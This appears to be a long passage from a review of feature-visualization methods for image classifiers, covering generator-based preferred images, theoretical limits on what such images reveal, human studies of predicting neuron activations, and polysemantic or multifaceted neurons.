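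In two other cases, preferred images led to predictions about a network that then held for ordinary inputs. Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. The generator can draw birds, so it was not the reason they were missing. When the researchers erased the bird from a photograph of a bird on a branch, the network still reported one. The other network names the activity in a video. The frames of the videos synthesized for it did not follow on from one another, and shuffling the frames of real videos made little difference to its answers. Both cases concern a network's output, and in both the decisive evidence came from the test on real inputs.

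### Why some preferred images lack a whole object

Many DGN-AM images do not show a complete object. Those for dog breeds often show patches of fur instead of a dog on four legs, and the school bus appears off to one side. Either the generator fails to draw these objects, or the neurons have no single preferred view. To investigate, Nguyen and colleagues chose five classes whose preferred images did not show the object in a complete, typical (canonical) view. They moved all the canonical photographs in each class into a new class, added altered copies of photographs until each of the ten resulting classes had about 1,300 images, and trained a network on all 1,005 classes.

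The neurons for the new canonical classes had canonical preferred images: a whole school bus with wheels and windows, an Irish terrier on its feet, and a tabby cat standing and facing the viewer. The preferred images for the remaining photographs resembled the earlier fragments and odd views. Nguyen and colleagues also counted the canonical photographs in the original training data for these classes and for five others whose preferred images had often been canonical from the start.

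| Preferred images not canonical | Canonical photographs | Preferred images often canonical | Canonical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling (a finch) | 49% |

The generator can evidently draw a whole bus, so inability does not explain why the original bus image lacks one. The shares support the other explanation, that a neuron trained on many different views gets a preferred image that shows no typical view. However, the researchers chose these ten classes by how their images looked, and the gap between cup and joystick is only one percentage point. The canonical neurons are also unusual. The one for school bus learned from about 26 original photographs (2 per cent of 1,300) and a great many altered copies of them.

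### Hidden neurons have no known answer

Both experiments work because researchers knew what each output neuron should prefer. They could train an output neuron on cut-up photographs and look for cuts in its preferred image. Nobody can assign a preference to a neuron in conv5 or fc6 this way, so there is nothing to compare its image with. The generator is also less suited to hidden neurons, because it learned to reproduce full-sized photographs, mostly of objects, and many hidden neurons prefer small patterns or things that don't resemble any object. Nguyen and colleagues raised this concern themselves and compared DGN-AM with two methods that use no generator.

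One comparison was between the generator method and the same group's earlier method, which starts from an average of real photographs and penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. Across all layers of CaffeNet, the two methods often agreed on what a neuron preferred. This evidence is useful but limited, because both methods use photographs to guide the result and could share some errors.

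The other comparison was with work by Bolei Zhou and co-workers on a version of AlexNet that classifies 205 kinds of places. They slid a patch across photographs, recorded where covering the image lowered a neuron's activation, and asked people to name what the important regions had in common. For neurons in the fifth layer, the DGN-AM images fell within the categories people had named. One image also showed that a neuron people had associated with television screens responded to people on television. Zhou's method measures responses to real photographs, so the agreement can't come from a shared generator. This agreement is the best evidence here for hidden neurons, though it covers example neurons in one layer and provides little evidence about fc6 and fc7, where DGN-AM images often blend several objects.

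Faces were an exception to the general agreement. DGN-AM rendered the faces of people and animals badly for neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6, and the older method showed better what these neurons preferred. So a generator can hide part of a neuron's preference as well as add to it. A linear generator, for example, hides any part of w that lies outside its range. Someone with only the DGN-AM images might have given these neurons the wrong name or none.

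### Networks that differ from the generator's encoder

The generator learned to reverse the fc6 layer of CaffeNet, so CaffeNet is both the network under study and part of the method. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the generator on other networks. It did well on the places network, which has nearly the same architecture but different training data. The images were less sharp for the video network, a heavily modified CaffeNet trained to recognize 101 human activities. The researchers suspected that the cause was either the change in architecture or the change from pictures of objects to pictures of people doing things.

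The tests on GoogLeNet and ResNet suggest that image quality depends on architecture, since both networks learned from the same ImageNet photographs as CaffeNet. Images got worse as the architecture became less like CaffeNet's, and ResNet, the least similar, had the worst. Yet ResNet classified photographs better than GoogLeNet, placing the correct class among its top five answers 93.3% of the time, against 88.9%. A worse image therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned less about an object. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that gradients may pass less well through very deep networks, but this too concerns the method and not the neuron's preference. Training a new generator for each network might help, but they thought it would take too many resources.

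This makes another of their results harder to interpret. They retrained CaffeNet twice, on 10% and on 25% of ImageNet, until each network classified all its training images correctly. On new photographs, the two networks were right 20.2% and 31.5% of the time, compared with 57.4% for a network trained on the full set. The preferred images for the two networks were recognizable but worse than those for the network trained on the full set. If the generator alone made images recognizable, the weaker networks should have had equally good ones. But a poorly trained network may also resemble the well-trained encoder less, so the loss of quality fits both explanations.

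Choosing the settings by eye also made recognizable images more likely, so the quality of the images is not by itself evidence about the neurons. The lack of correlation between activation and recognizability is what we would expect if the generator supplied the recognizable parts. However, Nguyen and colleagues gave no figures for it, and some neurons normally reach higher activations than others, so a comparison across neurons could miss a relationship that holds within each one. A clear picture of an object is therefore weak evidence that the neuron responds to everything the picture shows.

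### Are synthesized images processed like photographs?

The same difficulty arises without a generator. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues studied images from a 2017 method by Chris Olah and co-workers that uses no generator. Its prior consists of random shifts, rotations and changes of scale between steps, and it adjusts the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. Geirhos and colleagues reasoned that if the preferred image of a "cat" neuron explains how the network processes cats, the image should activate much the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

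They tested output neurons of Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet, since these neurons have a known class. For each layer, they compared the activations that two images caused using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both images put the layer's activations in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They calculated three averages: s_same for photographs of the same class, s_diff for photographs of different classes, and s_syn for synthesized images and photographs of the same class. They then rescaled the result:

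similarity = (s_syn − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A value of 1 means that a synthesized cat resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. If the averages were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.32, for example, the similarity would be (0.32 − 0.30) / (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.1. Geirhos and colleagues estimated that a full comparison would take about 1,800 years of computing, so they used ten randomly chosen classes, ten synthesized images per class, and a sample of the possible pairs.

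The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these images do not explain how the network processes natural images, even in middle layers that Olah and co-workers describe as responding to parts of objects.

A reviewer asked whether any unusual image would fail in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the baselines with two other photo datasets: ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for classifiers, and NINCO, which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Two photographs of the same class were still much more alike than a synthesized image and a photograph, except in the last few layers. An ordinary change of dataset therefore does not explain the result, though synthesized images may differ from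 ImageNet more than either dataset does.

The check also has a weakness, because it counts all the neurons in a layer, including those that don't affect the "cat" neuron. A photograph of a cat also activates neurons that respond to sofas and lawns, so an image without them will score lower even if it contains everything the "cat" neuron uses. The baseline for different classes only partly corrects for this.

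Geirhos and colleagues did not test DGN-AM. Its images look more like photographs and might do better on the check, but passing would not settle the question about the generator, because the better a generator imitates photographs, the less the check can reveal about what the generator has added. In an example they give, cows always stand on grass in the training data, so a neuron may respond to grass alone. A realistic image of a cow on grass would pass the check but still suggest the wrong name for the neuron. The cow plays the same role here as the table in the two-pixel example.

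### What a preferred input can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much the best possible preferred image could reveal about a neuron. They treat the neuron as a function f that takes an image with values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. A viewer receives the images that produce the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations, and must then predict f(x) for a new image x.

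A viewer who always guesses the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule for reading the images can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any function f, there is another function with the same two extreme images for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. This holds even if the viewer knows that f is a neural network, that f is made of linear pieces or that f never decreases as its inputs grow. In all these cases, the viewer cannot even be sure whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

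Two functions of a single number show why. The first, f, rises slowly from 0 at x = 0 to 0.05 at x = 0.9, then steeply to 1 at x = 1. The second, g, rises steeply from 0 at x = 0 to 0.95 at x = 0.1, then slowly to 1 at x = 1. Both are lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1, so the viewer receives the same information about each. At x = 0.5, however, f is about 0.03 and g is about 0.97. A neuron like f is active only near its preferred input, while a neuron like g is active for almost every input.

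Even for a linear function, the minimum and maximum don't determine the values elsewhere when there are two or more inputs. The functions x₁ and 1 − x₂, with inputs between 0 and 1, both reach their minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0. The linear neuron discussed earlier avoids this problem because fixing the length of the whole image made its preferred input proportional to its weights. If each pixel is limited separately, the preferred input shows only the sign of each weight. If the activation can change only slowly as the image changes, a viewer who knows the limit on that rate of change can tell high activations from low ones.

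The theorem doesn't depend on a generator and holds even if every detail of the image comes from the neuron. It concerns whether the image represents everything that drives the neuron and whether other inputs leave the neuron inactive. It also applies to photographs that activate a neuron strongly. But it is a worst-case result, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how often training produces neurons like their counterexamples. The counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they may still be rare. In experiments, people who see preferred images predict activations better than chance, which is possible if many real neurons are easier to read than the theorem's worst case.

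Someone with access to a network can also alter what its visualizations show while barely affecting its behaviour on ordinary images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using preferred images to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods, including real photographs.

### Replies and later tests

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) proposes a way to make synthesized images follow natural paths through a network. The search starts from a photograph x₀ and maximizes

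a(x) − λ‖f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x₀)‖,

where f_ℓ(x) is the list of activations in an early layer ℓ. The second term penalizes the image for moving away from the photograph as the network represents it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary visualizations again did badly on the path check. With a moderate λ, the new images passed, and on average they resembled photographs of the class more closely than those photographs resembled one another. With λ at zero, the images drifted towards ordinary visualizations.

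This shows that gradient ascent can produce images that the network processes much as it does natural ones, without a generator. But the objective directly rewards similar activations, which accounts for some of the improvement. The photograph also supplies most of the content. When the search started from a photograph of an iguana and increased the activation of the "school bus" neuron, one of the neurons the photograph inhibited most, it added school bus features. *Feature Accentuation* warns that an observer might wrongly conclude that the network had detected something like a bus in the iguana, and proposes masking the regions that did not affect the neuron in the original photograph.

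Görgün and colleagues ran a more basic test of whether a network assigns an output neuron's preferred image to that neuron's class. They compared their own method, VITAL, with the Olah method ("Fourier" below) and with MACO, a 2023 method that fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at a typical value and adjusts only its position. The last two networks are vision transformers, a newer architecture than convolutional networks.

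| Network | Fourier | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5% | 9.2% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1% | 66.1% | 99.97% |
| ViT-L-16 | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 17.0% | 24.9% | 89.6% |

An image can strongly activate its neuron and still fail this test if it activates another output neuron more. Nguyen and colleagues had noted that an image for "hartebeest" is also likely to activate the "impala" neuron. The errors in this test were often harder to understand because the answers were unrelated to the intended class. Görgün and colleagues attribute these errors to irrelevant features in the images.

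VITAL optimizes an image so that its activations have the same distribution as those of real photographs, instead of maximizing the activation. For each channel, it sorts the values from the synthesized image and from the reference photographs, then penalizes the squared difference between values of equal rank. If a channel's values are 5, 1 and 9 for the image and 2, 0 and 4 for the references, the method compares 1 with 0, 5 with 2 and 9 with 4. An image that repeats one feature everywhere has too many high values and receives a large penalty.

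The references are photographs of the class or, for a hidden neuron, the image patches that activate it most. The generated image could therefore show what is common in those photographs rather than what the neuron responds to. If most of the patches for a beak neuron contain grass, matching their activations will put grass in the image. Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the neuron, which reduces the problem to the extent that the estimate is right. CLIP, a separate network that matches images to text, identified the class of 66.6% of VITAL's images for ResNet50, compared with 69.1% for real photographs and 12.9% for MACO. That score measures how recognizable the images are, not whether the neuron uses everything in them. Görgün and colleagues think diffusion models are a promising way to make the images more realistic, but warn that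 they could add their own artifacts.

Comparing synthesized images with real examples can at least reveal large errors. *Probing the Probes* (2025) made this comparison for concept activation vectors, which are directions in a layer's activations that represent a concept. For six concepts, including boats, cats and pool tables, images from the Olah method were consistent with the photographs that best matched each direction. The images also looked much the same for two kinds of vector, one learned by classifying images and the other from segmentations, which outline the concept in each image. This agreement supports the general content of the synthesized images, but a viewer could not use them to find differences between the two kinds of vector.

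Even an image with the expected content can lie far outside the range of natural inputs. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied activation maximization to a model that predicts brain activity, targeting the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. The predicted response to the optimized image was about four times as high as the response to a portrait photograph. According to the paper, this shows only that the search found an input that activates the model's face-related directions more strongly than photographs can, not that the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

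## What people can predict from preferred inputs

Someone has to look at a preferred input and decide which concept it shows. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2016 that there is "no way to rigorously measure human-interpretability", but they argued that researchers should keep improving the images even if people can only judge them subjectively.

Later experiments tested the narrower question of whether people who have seen a neuron's preferred inputs can predict how it will respond to a new photograph. Someone who understands a neuron should be able to do this, so correct predictions are a proxy for understanding, but people can also predict correctly for other reasons.

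### The two-query task

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested people on neurons in the hidden layers of GoogLeNet. They treated each channel of a layer as one neuron and averaged its activation over all positions in the image. Each trial had four steps:

1. The screen showed nine reference images that strongly activate a neuron on one side, and nine with the lowest activations on the other.
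2. Two new photographs, the query images, appeared in the middle. One came from the photographs that activate the neuron most, and the other from those that activate it least.
3. The participant chose the query image that they thought activated the neuron strongly, and gave a confidence rating from 1 to 3.
4. The screen showed the correct answer.

A participant who guesses is right half the time. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images from the Olah method, except in a control condition, which had none. The researchers chose extreme query images to measure the best performance people could achieve. The strongly activating image ranked between 91st and 110th in activation among the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and the other was among the 20 lowest.

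Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 neurons. The second covered 80 neurons and had 23 participants, 13 of them without that background. It also varied the number of reference images.

| Experiment and reference images | Accuracy with synthetic images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| First: nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 82% | 92% |
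| Second: nine strongly and nine weakly activating | 72% | 91% |
| Second: one strongly activating | 64% | 73% |

Without reference images, accuracy was close to 50%, so the synthetic images clearly helped. If a participant knows the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guesses in the rest, accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2 × accuracy − 1. Accuracies of 72%, 82% and 92% then correspond to knowing the answer in 44%, 64% and 84% of the trials, respectively. The two experiments used different people and partly different layers, and the gap between their results for synthetic images suggests that 82% is not a stable estimate.

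Photographs were meant to be a simple baseline, but they led to more accurate, more confident and faster answers. In the first experiment, participants gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner with photographs. One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references because the query images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that an explanation is meant to show how a neuron behaves on natural inputs.

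The result weakens a main argument for synthesis, that a viewer cannot tell from a photograph of a lawn mower on grass whether the neuron responds to the mower or the grass. Nine photographs make this easier to tell than one, because the viewer can look for what they share. But even a single photograph helped more than a single synthetic image.

Experts did no better than other participants. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between randomly chosen neurons and neurons picked because their images looked easy to interpret, although only nine of the 45 neurons in that comparison were hand-picked. Participants varied widely in how intuitive they found the synthetic images, and the average rating was neutral. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer for difficult neurons. People can evidently choose correctly without being able to say what the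 neuron responds to.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Supporters claim that synthetic images isolate the feature that causes a neuron to respond. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) with a different pair of query images. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels in each. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the neuron more strongly.

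Four groups of 50 online participants each saw a different kind of reference image: synthetic images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. A fifth group of 50 saw no references. Average accuracy was 67% with synthetic images, between 66% and 67% with the other three kinds of image, and 60% without references.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the utility of an explanation in a way that suits these experiments:

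utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

By this measure, the synthetic images improved people's predictions by about 30 percentage points in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment but by only seven in the occlusion experiment.

Participants without references could do better than chance because the photographs contain clues. Covering a patch of blue sky rarely changes a neuron's activation much, while covering the main object often does. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible gives 63% accuracy, and so does always choosing the copy whose covered area varies less in colour. Seeing a neuron's preferred images therefore raised accuracy only about four percentage points above what a simple rule achieves with no knowledge of the neuron.

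The low scores may be partly due to the difficulty of the test. Two of the researchers took it and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. The partly blurred photographs, which show directly where the important patch is, helped no more than the other images. Accuracy also tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies, so in some trials the difference may have been too small to judge. Even so, the experiment gave no evidence that synthetic images help people identify causes better than photographs do.

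*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a repeat of the occlusion task with output neurons from three networks (ResNet50, VGG16 and a vision transformer). Images from the Olah method did not help significantly more than the control condition, and the transformer was significantly harder to interpret than the other two networks. Each output neuron corresponds to a known class, so one might expect images for these neurons to be the easiest to use.

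### Larger and newer networks

Researchers had reasons to hope that larger networks would be easier to read. A network with more neurons has less need to store several features in each one, and networks trained on more data make decisions that are more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks on the two-query task. They ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million captioned images. The study covered 767 neurons and collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

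With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every network. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old by then, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did worse. The researchers concluded that interpretability did not improve with a larger network, more data, a different architecture or a different training scheme. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) misreport this result in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, where they write that a larger network "does enhance" interpretability, perhaps because they left out a "not". The experiment could have missed small effects, because the researchers chose the number of neurons to detect differences of about ten percentage points. It also included no network with more than 89 million weights.

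Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network on which the researchers tested both. (They made no synthetic images for the vision transformers because they knew of no sound method.) Weak activation cannot explain the difference, since they tuned the method for each neuron until the synthetic images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. Synthetic images helped more with a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes (tiny alterations designed to fool a network) than with an ordinary ResNet-50, but still less than photographs did.

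The most serious result came when the researchers made the query images less extreme for two of the networks. They kept the same extreme reference images but took the queries from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations. A photograph at this level still activates the neuron more than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell close to chance when they were synthetic images. With photographs as references, it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Neurons that were easy to interpret in the original task were not necessarily easy to interpret in this one.

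The theorem by Geirhos and colleagues allows for this, since the highest and lowest points of a function need not reveal anything about the values in between. A neuron might also respond to one thing at its highest activations and to something else at lower ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations, which would have suggested such a change, but found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. A neuron could still shift gradually from responding to one kind of input to responding to another without producing a second peak.

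### Guessing the category

People can often solve the two-query task without knowing what the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron responds to fish scales. Its most strongly activating photographs show fish, and its weakest might all show dogs. If one query image shows a fish and the other a dog, a participant who hasn't noticed the scales will choose correctly, as will one who thinks the neuron responds to water.

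Colin and colleagues give an example from their data in which the weakly activating images show monkeys. People can easily see that the neuron is not a monkey detector, which is enough to choose the right query image, but it is hard to say what the strongly activating images have in common.

They tried to remove this shortcut in an experiment on 80 neurons of a ResNet50, with photographs as references. For each set of strongly activating photographs, they searched the 400 that activated the neuron least for ones with the same mix of ImageNet labels. If there were too few, they searched again using broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meaning. Average accuracy for single neurons was 78.8% without this control and 76.2% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But accuracy fell sharply in the deepest of the network's four blocks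 of layers, where guessing the category should help most because neurons there tend to respond to particular classes.

Guessing the category may still matter, even though the average difference was small. Many trials matched the images only by broad category, so a participant could still tell the two groups apart by a narrower one. Colin and colleagues looked through the trials and judged that the control had only partly worked. The occlusion task avoids this problem because both query images are copies of the same photograph. Accuracy was much lower on that task, but it also differs in other ways.

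### What a correct choice leaves open

Colin and colleagues, who mainly wanted to compare neurons with learned directions, call the score on the two-query task a "loose proxy" for interpretability. They say it measures visual coherence, or how clearly a set of images belongs together. A viewer can see that nine images belong together without knowing what connects them, and viewers don't have to name the connection to do the task.

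Even perfect accuracy would not show that a neuron detects one concept. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, and its reference images include both, a participant can match a query image of either one to the references and be right every time. A participant who thinks a neuron detects teapots, when it also responds moderately to jugs and kettles, will also be right every time as long as the other query image is a beach or a dog. Jugs and kettles would appear only if the experimenters chose query images from the middle of the neuron's response range, and accuracy fell sharply when they chose images even slightly closer to the middle.

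Above-chance accuracy is also compatible with a distributed code, as Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel acknowledge. They take participants' partial success as a sign that studying single neurons is not entirely misguided, but not as evidence against other codes.

None of these three studies by Borowski, Zimmermann and their co-workers tested DGN-AM, so their results do not apply directly to the images that Nguyen and colleagues made in 2016. Viewers might make better predictions from those images, which look more like photographs, or worse predictions if the generator's additions mislead them.

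### Asking for a name or a more exact prediction

Newer tests require more than choosing between two images, although many study directions found by sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), participants saw synthetic images, the most strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of where a feature was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new image, and others described the feature in their own words. Clicking on the right place requires more than recognizing the category, because a participant who has noticed only that all the images show birds does not know whether to click on the beak or the branch.

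Written descriptions let researchers check whether people agree. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a pilot study in which four people and two AI models looked at sets of four synthetic images for 100 features. They described what each set had in common and rated its clarity from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the images. The paper's own method, EnergyDPS, received higher ratings than MACO and led to more similar descriptions. Agreement does not show that the shared description is right, because all six raters may be describing something the generator added. The survey by Görgün and colleagues has the same limitation. It asked people to rate on a five-point scale how well synthetic images matched reference images and how interpretable they were. Neither kind of rating tests a prediction about the neuron.

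Testing people is also expensive. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would take more than 200,000 responses and about $25,000, and they released their data to help others develop automated tests. One automated test scores how alike a neuron's most strongly activating images are. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared such a score with the answers of 71 people to 1,000 questions and found that it matched human judgments of similarity well. However, such a score measures the same coherence as the two-query task and leaves out inputs that activate the neuron less strongly.

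Researchers can also have an AI model name the concept and then test the name. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) did this for neurons in language models, whose inputs are texts. GPT-4o mini read the passages that activated a neuron most and wrote a description of it. It then tried to sort 20 new passages into the ten that activated the neuron and the ten that did not, using only this description. Across 100 randomly chosen neurons, the average accuracy was 56.5% to 66.7% for three ordinary language models and 86.6% for a model designed to have interpretable neurons. Guessing would give 50%. This test depends on the name itself, unlike a choice between two images. It includes some moderate activations, though it favours strong ones.

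A test with equal numbers of active and silent examples can still make a description look better than it is. Suppose a description fits 90% of the inputs that activate a neuron and 10% of those that do not, so it scores 90% accuracy on the test. If the neuron is active for one input in 1,000, then 100,000 inputs include 100 that activate it, and the description fits 90 of these. It also fits 9,990 of the other 99,900, so fewer than 1% of the inputs that fit the description would activate the neuron.

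*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adapts the describe-and-predict test to images and asks for more detailed predictions. In its user study, 21 participants worked out the concept behind a feature from five strongly activating photographs. They then predicted whether the activation would be low, medium or high in each of 16 patches of ten photographs, half of them chosen at random. The study covered only two features, bodies of water and leafless branches, and still took participants 25 minutes on average.

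Random photographs may rarely include the most informative cases, those that differ from the named concept in only one respect. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute and tested whether the feature matched to that attribute changed in the expected direction while the other features stayed the same. Such pairs could also test a single neuron. If it is supposed to detect red wings, changing the wings from red to blue should lower its activation, but changing the shape of the beak should not.

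## Facets of one concept or several unrelated concepts

Someone who reads a preferred image correctly can still give its neuron the wrong name, because the image may show only one of the things that activate the neuron. A set of photographs can mislead in the same way. The neuron that Yosinski and colleagues label conv5_2 responded to both dog faces and flowers, but its top nine photographs did not reveal the response to flowers. Those nine were fewer than one in 100,000 of the training images.

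A neighbouring neuron, conv5_151, has a similar problem. Its top nine photographs all showed human faces, but it also responded to the faces of a cat and lions. Although ImageNet has no class for faces, the name "face detector" covers all of these, whereas no ordinary word covers both dog faces and flowers.

### Invariant, broad and polysemantic neurons

A neuron that responds to several different-looking things may be invariant, may detect a broader concept than its image suggests, or may be polysemantic.

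| Neuron | Inputs that activate it | Error in naming it after one image | Likely response to a new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Red peppers, green peppers | None: "pepper" is right, though the image omits some colours | Strong for an orange pepper |
| Detector of a broader concept | Turtles, scuba divers, sharks | The name is too narrow | Strong for other things underwater, such as a submarine |
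| Polysemantic | Cat faces, fronts of cars | The name leaves out an unrelated concept | Neither concept predicts the response to the other |

A list of inputs is not enough to tell these cases apart, since anyone can invent a category that contains both cats and cars. The last column offers a better test, because only a real broader concept lets us predict how the neuron will respond to inputs nobody has tried yet. Unrelated objects may also share a simple visual feature, such as a round outline. A neuron that responds to that outline has only one trigger, but it would look polysemantic to someone who sorts photographs by object.

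### How one preferred input can hide another

Consider a neuron that computes the larger of two weighted sums,

a(x) = max(u·x, v·x),

where u is a pattern found in cat faces and v a pattern found in the fronts of cars. Let u = (2, 0) and v = (0, 1.9), and fix the length of x at 1. The preferred input is (1, 0), a pure cat, with an activation of 2. The input (0, 1), a pure car, reaches 1.9, or 95% of the maximum, yet the preferred input contains no trace of it.

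Each run of the search finds one trigger, which depends on the starting point. The gradient is u wherever u·x is the larger sum and v wherever v·x is. At (0.8, 0.6), the sums are 1.6 and 1.14, so a search that starts there climbs to the cat. At (0.6, 0.8), they are 1.2 and 1.52, so a search that starts there climbs to the car.

The result changes if the neuron adds the two sums, a(x) = u·x + v·x. A pure cat still produces 2 and a pure car 1.9, so photographs of either would activate the neuron as before. But the preferred input is now a blend of cat and car, about (0.72, 0.69), which produces an activation of 2.76, and the search reaches it from any starting point. The same blend would produce only about 1.45 in the neuron that takes the maximum. Real neurons are more complicated than either example, but the comparison shows that a blended image can come from a neuron that responds well to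 each ingredient alone.

The simplest way to look for several triggers is to start from different random images. Yosinski and colleagues did this for every neuron and suggested that the differences between the results show what the neuron is invariant to. The results varied more in higher layers, and the variation increased sharply between conv5 and fc6. However, Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had found in 2009 that random starts usually led to the same image.

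### The multifaceted algorithm

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, used photographs to choose the starting points. Their algorithm has six steps:

1. Run a set of photographs through CaffeNet and record the fc7 code of each, which consists of 4,096 activations.
2. Reduce each code to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the codes vary most.
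3. Arrange the photographs on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that places items with similar codes close together.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, which assigns each photograph to the nearest of ten centres, moves each centre to the middle of its photographs and repeats.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest to each centre, pixel by pixel.
6. Run activation maximization from each of these ten mean images instead of from noise.

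For an output neuron, the photographs were the roughly 1,300 training images of its class. For a hidden neuron, they were the 1,000 images or image patches that activated it most, taken from the 50,000 validation photographs, and the codes came from the neuron's own layer. A convolutional layer has a separate code for each position, consisting of the activations of all its channels at that position (384 numbers in conv3). The image prior penalized differences between neighbouring pixels and shifted the image at random between steps.

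In earlier images, one part could develop towards a red pepper and another towards a green one, because nothing specified which kind to draw. The algorithm addresses this by starting from the average of 15 similar photographs, which favours one kind throughout the image. Averages of 15 worked better than single photographs or averages of 50, 100 or 200.

The images for output neurons reflected the variety within each class. Those for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on white, several red ones, yellow ones, and green ones on the plant or on a cutting board. The "movie theater" images showed rows of seats and also the outside of the building by day and by night. The "bow tie" images showed ties on a white background, on people and on cats. Some "grocery store" images showed rows of produce, and others showed a storefront seen from the parking lot. CaffeNet's top classes for two of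 the produce images were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second.

The variety in these results could come from the neuron or from the starting images. To investigate, Nguyen and colleagues mixed two photographs from different clusters in varying proportions and started the search from each mixture. The search usually produced one type of image or the other, not a hybrid. Mixtures of a close-up of ostrich heads and a distant view of ostriches on a plain led to either heads against a blue sky or birds on grass, often with a different number of ostriches than in the photograph.

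The search did not always preserve what was in the starting image. When it started from photographs of stuffed and cut-open peppers, it produced whole peppers. Nguyen and colleagues offered three explanations: the two kinds of pepper share so many details that the starting image had too little influence, the network had never learned to link stuffing with peppers, or whole peppers were so common in training that the search drifted towards them. The opposite happened with the "fishing reel" neuron, where a search that started from a photograph of a fish on grass added more fish and no reels. Fish often appear with reels in that class, so the neuron may respond to them. But the example also shows that a facet image can consist mostly of things already in the starting photograph.

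Nguyen and colleagues chose ten facets by hand, so the number does not come from the neuron either. With that setting, k-means divides the map into ten clusters whether the photographs form two natural groups or thirty. The researchers described finding the true number as an important open question.

### Facets in each layer

| CaffeNet layer | What the facet images showed |
|---|---|
| conv1 and conv2 | No noticeable differences between facets |
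| conv3 to conv5 | First small differences in rotation, pose and colour, then increasingly in the number and type of objects |
| fc6 and fc7 | Blends of very different objects, often the same blend from every starting image |
| fc8 | Clearly different views, all belonging to one class |

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the growing variety to greater invariance in higher layers, where neurons tolerate larger changes in the image. Training on class labels would produce the pattern in fc8. The examples for the table's upper rows are weaker evidence about typical neurons because the researchers picked them by hand to show the variety.

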